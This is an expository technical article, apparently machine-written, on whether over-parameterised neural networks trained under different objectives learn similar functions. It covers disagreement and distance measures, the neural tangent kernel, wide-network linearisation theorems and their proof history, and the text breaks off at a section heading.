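# Do wide, deep neural networks trained under different objectives learn similar functions?

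## Training objectives, over-parameterised networks and similar functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and uses its weights $w$ to compute an output $f(x;w)$, such as a score for each of ten classes. Training searches for weights that make the outputs fit a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit equally well but may give different answers on new inputs. The objective is the quantity that training minimises. Its effect on the final function is known precisely only for some kinds of network, mainly extremely wide ones, where a fixed function of pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs training.

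### How training picks a function

A neural network is a chain of layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 53 ways to compare networks, writes this chain as a composition, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of layers $L$ is the network's depth, and the number of units, or neurons, in a layer is that layer's width. The predictive function is the map from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes, whatever weights produce it.

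Training a network means minimising a quantity called the objective. For numerical targets the usual choice is squared loss, the average of $(f(x_i;w)-y_i)^2$ over the training examples. For classification it is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss on an example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. Squared loss reaches zero when every output equals its target, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling, without ever reaching zero, as the scores of the correct classes rise further above the others. Minimising the plain average loss over the training set is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Other objectives count some examples more heavily, perturb the inputs, or penalise large network weights.

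Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Engineers usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step on a small random batch of examples. The training procedure therefore includes the optimiser, the initial weights, the batch size and the stopping time as well as the objective.

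A network is over-parameterised when it has enough weights to fit every training example exactly, usually in many ways. A function that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolator. For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the only training example is the input $(1,0)$ with target 1. Any model with $w_1 = 1$ is an interpolator, whatever the value of $w_2$. The output at the new input $(0,1)$ is $w_2$, so the training data don't constrain it.

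The data do not determine $w_2$, so its final value depends on the objective and the starting point. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its initial value. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights shrinks $w_2$ to zero and leaves $w_1$ slightly below 1. A training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Without the penalty, this bias comes from the starting point.

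Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general case for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by two weight matrices in turn. All weights that minimise squared loss satisfy $W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx}$, where $\Sigma_{xx}$ measures how the training inputs vary together and $\Sigma_{yx}$ measures how the targets vary with them. This condition constrains $W_2W_1$ only on the span of the training inputs, leaving the function free in all other directions. Nobody has a comparable description of the full set of solutions for networks with nonlinear layers.

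### Same outputs, same classes, same accuracy

Two networks trained under different objectives could be similar in several senses. In the strictest sense, they give the same output for every possible input, $f_A(x) = f_B(x)$ for all $x$. In a weaker sense, they predict the same class on typical inputs, meaning inputs drawn from the training distribution. In the weakest sense, which is the easiest to check from published results, they reach the same accuracy.

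Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different predictions, because accuracy measures how many inputs a classifier gets wrong, not which ones. Suppose two binary classifiers are each correct on 95% of inputs. Because there are only two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both fail on the same 5% of inputs, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, they are expected to disagree on $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, of inputs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives this case as an agreement rate of 90.5%. If they share no errors, they disagree on 10% of inputs, slightly more than if their errors were independent.

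For any number of classes, the rate at which two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the upper limit in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. This limit is tight only when both networks are very accurate. Two classifiers with 99.9% accuracy can differ on at most 0.2% of inputs, but two with 76% accuracy can differ on up to 48%.

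Networks that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same accuracy but classify particular images differently. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same type of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Most of that spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half and picked the best quarter of runs on one half, those runs beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Yet one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs, so there is a 46% chance that exactly one of two random runs classifies it correctly.

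Two networks can predict the same classes and still produce different outputs. If one gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and the other gives it 0.99, both predict "cat", but a user should draw very different conclusions from them. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about binary classifiers. Their predictions depend only on the sign of an underlying score, so two models can have similar accuracy and few conflicting predictions even when their scores are far apart.

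### Measuring the distance between two functions

A function-space distance puts a number on how far two networks' outputs differ over a stated set or distribution of inputs. The strictest is the largest gap over a set $S$,

$$d_{\max}(f,g) = \max_{x \in S} |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

A proof that two networks agree at every input is a proof that this quantity is zero with $S$ as the whole input space. Measuring it is another matter, since a finite sample can miss the worst input. Experiments more often use the mean squared gap under an input distribution $P$,

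$$D(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[|f(x) - g(x)|^2\big],$$

or its square root. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, estimate it by averaging over a sample, and found that a few hundred examples usually bring the estimate within a few percent. The average can hide a rare but severe difference. Two functions that coincide except on one input in a thousand, where they differ by 10, have a mean squared gap of 0.1 and a largest gap of 10.

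The mean squared gap has a useful link to prediction error. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity about the average of two models, $\bar f = \tfrac12(f_1 + f_2)$:

$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error against the true targets. Two models disagree exactly to the extent that averaging them would reduce the error. If both errors are at most $\varepsilon$, the gap is at most $4\varepsilon$, but accuracy is not necessary: two poor models agree closely whenever their average is just as poor.

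Eaton and colleagues derive a guarantee for neural networks from this. The average of two networks of size $n$ is itself a network of size $2n$, so its error cannot be lower than $R_{2n}$, the best error possible at that size. The gap between two networks whose errors are both close to $R_n$, the best possible at size $n$, is therefore at most about $4(R_n - R_{2n})$. If doubling the size would barely reduce the error, near-optimal networks must closely agree, however different their weights. But the networks must nearly minimise the error over the whole input distribution, across all architectures of their size, and fitting a finite training set exactly does not ensure that. The guarantee also compares networks trained with the same kind of objective.

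For classifiers the most common measure is the disagreement rate, also known as churn:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i) \neq \arg\max_c g_c(x_i)\big].$$

The rate at which two networks predict different classes is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything except the top class. Bhojanapalli and colleagues relate this rate to the networks' class probabilities. A network's confidence here is the difference between its highest and second-highest class probabilities. Two networks can predict different classes for an input only if the absolute differences between their class probabilities sum to at least the smaller of their two confidences. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore flip the predicted class near a decision boundary, where confidence is low, while even a large change may not flip it far from the boundary.

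To compare the probabilities directly one can use a divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when two distributions match but changes if one swaps them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence repairs this by comparing each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|m).$$

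Averaged over inputs, it registers the difference between 0.51 and 0.99 that the disagreement rate misses.

Raw agreement largely reflects accuracy, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. A disagreement rate of 5% is low for a difficult problem with many classes and high for an easy binary one, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. One remedy is to divide the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the models. Another is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, independent errors would make the models jointly right or jointly wrong at the rate $c_{\exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. With $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the observed rate, the corrected score is

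$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\exp}}{1 - c_{\exp}}.$$

This measure, called error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to records of which answers were right. For the two classifiers with 95% accuracy, it equals 1 when they fail on the same inputs, 0 when their errors are independent, and about −0.05 when their errors never coincide.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that error consistency ($\kappa$) is undefined for two perfect classifiers and zero whenever exactly one of them is perfect. A difference in accuracy also limits the score. A classifier with 95% accuracy and one with 75% can both be right or both be wrong on at most 80% of inputs, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.27 even if every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one. Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a model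 gives. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends it to a score called CAPA, which uses the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options and allows for the chance that two wrong models pick the same option.

### The choice of inputs

All these measures depend on a set or distribution of inputs, and changing it can change how similar the same two models appear. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, compute agreement both on held-out test data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. In one two-dimensional example, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) and a small neural network both reach 94% accuracy but agree on only 45% of the space. Conversely, a logistic regression and a decision tree agree on 95% of the space but differ in accuracy by 12 percentage points, because a disproportionate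 share of the test points falls in the thin strips where their predictions differ.

Santos and colleagues compared decision trees before and after pruning on 92 small datasets. Agreement on test points and agreement on uniformly sampled inputs correlated at 0.745. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test points but less than 30% of the input space. Decision trees on tabular data are simple models, and uniform sampling is a harsh test for images, since a uniformly random grid of pixels looks like static. Still, the two-weight example leads one to expect lower agreement away from the data, because training data constrain a function more where the data lie than elsewhere.

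Braun and colleagues demonstrate this in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They changed the first-layer weights only in directions that no training image uses, such as pixels that are black in every training image. This left the outputs on the training images unchanged and did not raise test error. When they added random noise to the test images, however, the altered networks did worse than the originals. A claim that two networks learned similar functions should therefore specify the input distribution, because agreement on ordinary test data is weak evidence of agreement on inputs from outside the training distribution.

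### Weights and internal representations

Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. In a ReLU network, so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, argues that because of these two symmetries, comparing weights directly does not reliably measure functional similarity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) likewise warns that the distance between two sets of trained weights may be unrelated to how similarly the networks behave.

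Benjamin and colleagues trained one architecture from three random initialisations on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the weights and outputs after every pass through the data. The networks' weights started far apart and kept moving further apart. But the functions they computed were almost the same at the start, changed in much the same way early in training, and diverged only late. All three networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached about 50% accuracy on new images. The experiment is small, but it suggests that any differences random initialisation makes to the function appear mainly towards the end of training.

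A network's internal representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer's neurons produce for it. Recent analyses show that networks with the same representations can compute different functions, and that networks with different representations can compute the same function. Much research nevertheless compares networks by their representations, often assuming that networks with similar representations do similar things. In the two-layer linear network of Braun and colleagues, the hidden representation is $h = W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, can change the representation drastically, but the product $W_2W_1$, and therefore the function, stays the same. If only $W_2$ changes, the representation is identical and the function is different.

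Hidden representations can also change greatly in nonlinear networks without changing the predicted classes. Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden activity of their MNIST network so that the representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, and no predicted class on the training set changed. Trained networks do not normally look like this, and the linear theory suggests a reason. When a linear network solves the task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the training data completely determine how similar its hidden representations are to one another. Two networks may therefore have similar representations more because both were driven towards small weights than because they compute the same function. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's representation predicted another's depended mainly on the networks' class of solution,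 and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, seem to reach a conflicting result. They prove that representational similarity is sufficient, but not necessary, for functional similarity. The conflict comes mostly from how they define functional similarity. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains the same information about it, so that ideal output layers could make equally good predictions from either. Two networks with identical hidden layers and different output layers meet this definition even though they give different answers. According to both papers, networks can match in function while differing internally. A question about predictive functions is best answered by comparing outputs, since representations are at best indirect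 evidence.

### Two seeds as the baseline

If a network trained with squared loss and another trained with cross-entropy disagree on 6% of test images, the difference in loss may not be the cause, because two networks trained with the same loss also disagree. The random seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and any random alterations to the training images. Jordan defines a training algorithm as everything except the seed, so a rerun with a new seed shows how much the learned function varies when the algorithm stays the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of benchmark scores for fine-tuned language models, uses such reruns as the control condition and compares them to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of a ruler. In that study, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually report.

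Image classifiers have a substantial baseline rate of disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pairs of networks with about 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 disagreed on 5.7% of test images when only the sources of randomness differed. Independent errors at that accuracy would have produced more than 11% disagreement, so the networks share many of their mistakes. They disagreed on 2.6% of the images that one network classified correctly and 54% of those it got wrong. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark with a thousand classes, networks with 76% accuracy disagreed on 15.2% of images. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that disagreement between seeds roughly equals the error rate. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 6% this rule predicts, but the ImageNet figure is well below the predicted 24%.

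With the baseline in hand, one can separate the effect of the objective from the effect of chance. Let $f_A$ and $f_A'$ be two independent runs under objective A, and $f_B$ and $f_B'$ two under objective B. Write $\|f-g\|^2$ for the mean squared gap and $\bar f_A$, $\bar f_B$ for the functions that result from averaging each objective's outputs over all seeds. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|f_A - f_B\|^2 - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|f_A - f_A'\|^2 - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|f_B - f_B'\|^2 = \|\bar f_A - \bar f_B\|^2.$$

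Subtracting the average gap within objectives from the gap between them gives exactly the squared distance between the two average functions. For the disagreement rate, the same subtraction gives half the squared distance between the two objectives' predicted-class frequencies across seeds. Even if the distance between the average functions is zero, one objective's runs could still vary more widely around that average than the other's.

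The identity assumes independent seeds, but experimenters often start both objectives from the same initial weights to reduce noise. The baseline runs must then share initial weights too. In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues with a smaller network, fixing the initial weights cut disagreement between runs from 8.0% to 5.7%, while fixing only the order of the examples barely changed it. Fixing both eliminated disagreement on CPUs but left 3.7% on GPUs, whose arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run.

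## Why a very wide network trains like a linear model

The two-weight model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is easy to analyse because its gradient with respect to the weights is the input $x$, which training never changes. A neural network's gradient changes whenever its weights do, but in a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, it changes so little that the network follows almost the same path during training as a model that is linear in its weights.

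### From weight changes to output changes

Suppose the objective depends on the weights only through the fitted outputs, the network's values on its $N$ training inputs, and write it as $\mathcal{C}(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N))$. The mathematics is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A weight affects the objective only by way of the fitted outputs, so the chain rule gives

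$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla_w \mathcal{C} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial f(x_i)}\,\nabla_w f(x_i;w).$$

As the weights move, so does the output at every input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set. Applying the chain rule again gives

$$\frac{d f(x;w)}{dt} = \nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_w(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial f(x_i)},$$

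where

$$K_w(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w).$$

The function $K_w$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how strongly training on one input moves the output at another. In the two-weight model it is the inner product $x\cdot x'$. For the training input $(1,0)$ and the new input $(0,1)$, the kernel is zero, so training never moved the output at $(0,1)$. For the new input $(1,1)$, the kernel is 1, the same as for the training input with itself, so training changes the outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ by the same amount.

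The equation is exact at any width and for any differentiable loss. The loss enters only through the factors $\partial \mathcal{C}/\partial f(x_i)$, one per training example. For squared loss, each factor is proportional to the current error $f(x_i)-y_i$. Because $K_w$ depends on the weights, one can't solve for the outputs without also tracking the kernel.

### Why the kernel barely changes

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single number as input:

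$$f(x;w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh. Each $v_i$ is a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, that stays fixed, and training changes only the $w_i$, which start as standard normal random numbers. The derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$ is $v_i\sigma'(w_ix)x/\sqrt m$, so the kernel is an average over the neurons:

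$$K_w(x,x') = \frac{xx'}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma'(w_ix)\,\sigma'(w_ix').$$

At the start of training, the kernel is an average of $m$ independent random terms. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as $m$ grows, so two random seeds give nearly the same kernel when $m$ is large.

The kernel then stays near that value because a change in the output is spread over many weights, each of which moves only slightly. Moving one weight changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m$ times the distance it moves. To change the output by 1, all $m$ weights can each move by about $1/\sqrt m$, since $m \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$. The network's curvature adds a correction that depends on the square of each movement, and these corrections sum to at most about $m\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\tfrac1m = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}$. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about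 0.01, and curvature contributes only about 0.01 to a change of size 1.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin reject the explanation that a very wide network is nearly linear because its weights hardly move. Each weight changes very little, but the straight-line distance between the initial and final weight vectors is of order 1 at every width. That distance is at least the initial error on a training example divided by the largest gradient norm along the way, and both of these stay of order 1 as the width grows.

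They trace the effect instead to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the one-layer example the Hessian is diagonal, with entries $v_i\sigma''(w_ix)x^2/\sqrt m$. Its spectral norm, the largest curvature in any direction, is therefore of order $1/\sqrt m$, while the gradient's length is of order 1. If the spectral norm stays below $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most order $\varepsilon R$ in that region.

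In a deeper network, a change to an early weight passes through every later layer, and the Hessian is no longer diagonal. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that its spectral norm is still of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, within any fixed distance of random initial weights, where $m$ is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It fails if the network has a narrow bottleneck layer, or if the output passes through a nonlinear function, which adds a curvature term that does not shrink with width. A classifier's raw scores can therefore be almost linear in the weights when its softmax probabilities are not.

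Jacot and colleagues give a recipe for the limiting kernel $\Theta$ of a deep network, layer by layer. Let $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')$ be the covariance, over random initial weights, of the values that layer $\ell$ computes for $x$ and $x'$ before applying the nonlinearity. Then $\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}$ and

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x'),$$

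where $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')$ is the average of $\sigma'(u)\sigma'(u')$ over Gaussian variables $u,u'$ with covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. The product is the contribution of the earlier layers' weights, and the added term is the contribution of the last layer's. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights and biases, but not on the labels or the loss. The network's initial function, by contrast, remains random however wide the network is. Two very wide networks with different seeds share a kernel but start from different functions.

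### The linearised network

If the kernel hardly changes, one can replace the network by its first-order approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}(x;w) = f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This linearised network is linear in its weights but usually not in its input, because the gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ can be a complicated function of $x$. Its kernel is $K_0 = K_{w_0}$ throughout training, so under gradient flow

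$$\frac{d f^{\mathrm{lin}}_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_0(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial f(x_i)}\Big|_{f^{\mathrm{lin}}_t}.$$

This equation no longer contains the weights. Writing it for each of the $N$ training inputs gives $N$ equations in the $N$ fitted outputs, and their solution determines how the output changes at every other input. The equations are linear for squared loss and have a closed-form solution, while for other losses one can solve them numerically. Changing the loss changes the factors $\partial\mathcal{C}/\partial f(x_i)$ but not $K_0$.

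The same approach can handle a common penalty on the distance between the weights and their initial values. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, add $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ to the objective. This adds the term $-\beta\,(f^{\mathrm{lin}}_t(x)-f_0(x))$ to the equation for the outputs, which pulls every output back towards its initial value.

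### The approximation theorem

Plenk and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a network of width $m$ can stray from its linearised version when both start from the same weights and train on the same objective:

$$\sup_{x,\;t\ge 0}\big\|f_t(x)-f^{\mathrm{lin}}_t(x)\big\| \le C\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}.$$

The bound covers all inputs in a bounded region and all training times, so it controls the largest gap between the two functions, the strictest of the function-space distances. For large enough $m$, it holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the random initial weights. The constants $C$ and $c$ do not depend on the width. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound requires four times the width, and so about sixteen times as many weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers.

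The theorem has several conditions:

- The depth and the training set stay fixed while the width tends to infinity. A network that grows deeper as it grows wider can behave differently.
- The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of terms. The output layer is linear, with any softmax counted as part of the loss.
- The nonlinearity is smooth, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU.
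- Training follows gradient flow. In practice this means a small learning rate.
- Without a penalty, the loss must be strictly convex in the outputs, and its squared gradient must stay between two fixed multiples of the loss's distance from its minimum.

The last condition makes the loss fall exponentially fast, so the weights move only a bounded distance and stay in the region where the Hessian is small. Squared loss meets this condition exactly, but ordinary cross-entropy doesn't, because training with it keeps increasing the gaps between the scores indefinitely.

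### Scaling as well as width

Whether a wide network is in this regime also depends on how the size of its output scales with the weights, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. If we divide the sum in the one-layer network by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, each weight has much less influence on the output, so it has to move much further, and curvature matters at every width.

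| Approximate size | Sum divided by $\sqrt m$ | Sum divided by $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the output of moving one weight by 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Movement per weight needed to change the output by 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |
| Contribution of curvature to that change | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |

For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues condense this into a single number,

$$\kappa = \|f_0-y\|\cdot\frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla_w f\|^2},$$

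where $\|f_0-y\|$ is the initial distance from the targets and $H$ is the Hessian. When $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the gradient changes noticeably, and training is "lazy", their name for the kernel regime. If the network multiplies its sum by $\alpha(m)$, the Hessian is at most of order $\alpha(m)$ and the squared gradient is of order $m\,\alpha(m)^2$. Their ratio is then about $1/(m\,\alpha(m))$, which vanishes for $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$ but not for $\alpha(m)=1/m$.

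A model does not have to be wide to train lazily. If a smooth model's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a large constant $\alpha$ reduces $\kappa$ in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so even a small model can train lazily. Chizat and colleagues did this to VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. As they raised $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$ without changing the architecture, test accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off, as expected if the network had reached its linearised limit.

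Liu, Zhu and Belkin accept that rescaling makes a model lazy but deny that it explains why wide networks are lazy. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the targets by $\alpha$, so it makes $\kappa$ small by shrinking the first factor, the distance to the targets. An ordinary wide network starts at a distance of order 1 from its targets, and its $\kappa$ is small because the Hessian is small. The objection applies to the general rescaling argument more than to Chizat and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks, which also relies on the Hessian. Both papers agree that networks enter the kernel regime as all their layers widen under the standard random initialisation, in which the variance of a weight is inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer. Other scalings allow even infinitely wide networks to learn features.

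### How the proof was built and repaired

Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layer widths go to infinity, the kernel becomes deterministic at initialisation and then stays constant up to any fixed training time. They took the widths to infinity one layer at a time, which simplifies the proof but gives no error bound for a finite-width network. They also trained four-layer ReLU networks and found that after 200 steps the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

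Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, set out to prove a stronger result. They widened all the hidden layers together and allowed gradient descent with finite steps, provided the learning rate is below a threshold that depends on the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues on the training set. For squared loss, they claimed an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ at all training times.

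Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) found two flaws in the proof while extending it to reweighted objectives in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. First, in converting between two ways of scaling the weights, the proof gave the first layer a learning rate that vanishes as the network widens. They fixed this by showing that, for inputs of bounded length, the first layer's gradient is of the same order as the other layers' gradients, so the first layer needs no smaller learning rate. Second, the proof needed the output's derivatives with respect to the values inside each hidden layer to change by at most $1/\sqrt m$ times the distance the weights move. Zhai and colleagues found that for a change to a single bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, the argument gave a bound without the factor $1/\sqrt m$.

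Zhai and colleagues' repair starts the output layer's weights at zero and leaves the other layers random. The output weights then stay small during training, and so do the derivatives that pass back through them. They obtain an error of order $m^{-1/4}$, which they can improve to $m^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon>0$. The repair also changes the network under study, because when the output weights are zero, no earlier weight affects the output at first. The initial kernel therefore contains only the output layer's contribution, and training the linearised network in the repaired theorem is equivalent to training an output layer on fixed random features.

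Liu, Zhu and Belkin's 2020 bound on the Hessian closes the gap without this restriction. The problematic term in Zhai and colleagues' analysis is proportional to the derivative of the output with respect to a single neuron, and they bounded it only by a constant. With random Gaussian weights, the output's sensitivity is spread across all the neurons in a layer, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that even the largest of these derivatives is of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. Plenk and colleagues build on this bound and keep the random output weights. The 2019 conclusion therefore still holds for smooth nonlinearities, with an extra logarithmic factor.

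### Networks of realistic width

The proofs of these theorems require widths far beyond those of real networks, but they use worst-case estimates, so the approximation could be good at much smaller widths. Lee and colleagues tested this by training networks alongside their linearised versions. One was a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and SGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of each previous step. The linearised version closely predicted the course of training. Across their experiments, the approximation error shrank with width and grew with the size of the training set. Predictions were also better with the network's own initial kernel than with the infinite-width kernel, since at finite width the kernel still varies from seed to seed.

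Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They trained ReLU networks 10,000 neurons wide on simulated data with 15 input variables, and compared them with kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs. Under squared loss, an infinitely wide network that starts from the zero function and trains forever ends up making the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. Over 50 simulated datasets, the average root mean squared test error was 0.207 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.192 for those with two. For kernel regression with several versions of the NTK, it was between 0.063 and 0.084. Errors this far apart mean that the functions differ too. For one hidden layer, the root mean squared gap between the network and the matching kernel predictor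 must average at least 0.14.

This is evidence against assuming that a width of 10,000 guarantees kernel behaviour, but it does not show that the kernel changed during training. The networks trained for a fixed 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data, and the paper does not report their training error. Jacot and colleagues show that when the kernel is constant, the part of the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so parts with small eigenvalues may take extremely long to learn. A network could therefore follow its linearised version perfectly and still be far from the endpoint after 3,000 passes. Random initial outputs would also leave some error at new inputs.

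Liu, Tai and colleagues' second argument is weaker. Regression with a kernel that describes untrained networks did as well as regression with the NTK, and they consider this incompatible with the theory because an untrained network has learned nothing. But regression with that kernel uses the training targets, and Lee and colleagues show that it corresponds to training only the output layer of an infinitely wide network.

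In a harder test on image classification, Chizat and colleagues widened VGG-11 eightfold and a residual network sevenfold, then trained each on CIFAR-10 both in the ordinary way and in linearised form. The ordinary networks reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, while the linearised ones reached only 61.7% and 56.7%. Unfinished training complicates this comparison too, since the linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly. Even so, the ordinary networks clearly did not follow their linearised versions, despite the extra width. The training procedure probably explains part of the difference from Lee and colleagues' residual network. Lee and colleagues used squared loss and a learning rate small enough to approximate gradient flow, while Chizat and colleagues used cross-entropy and chose the learning rate by cross-validation.

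## Why the objective can drop out of the final function

In a linearised network, changing the loss changes how fast each training output moves, so two objectives usually take the weights along different paths. Those paths can still end at the same function. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove this for a broad class of losses. The argument has five premises:

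1. The network is linear in its weights.
2. Gradient descent moves the weights only within the span of the training gradients. In other words, the total change is a combination of the vectors $\nabla_w f(x_i;w_0)$, one for each training input.
3. For any given fitted outputs, exactly one set of weights within that span produces them.
4. Both objectives lead to the same fitted outputs.
5. Both runs start from the same weights.

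If all five conditions hold, both runs end at the same weights, and the two functions agree at every input, however far from the training data. For real networks, this holds only approximately. If each network ends within $\varepsilon$ of its linearised version, the two networks end within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Plenk and colleagues' approximation theorem shows that $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$ if both objectives meet the theorem's conditions.

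### Why the weights can end in only one place

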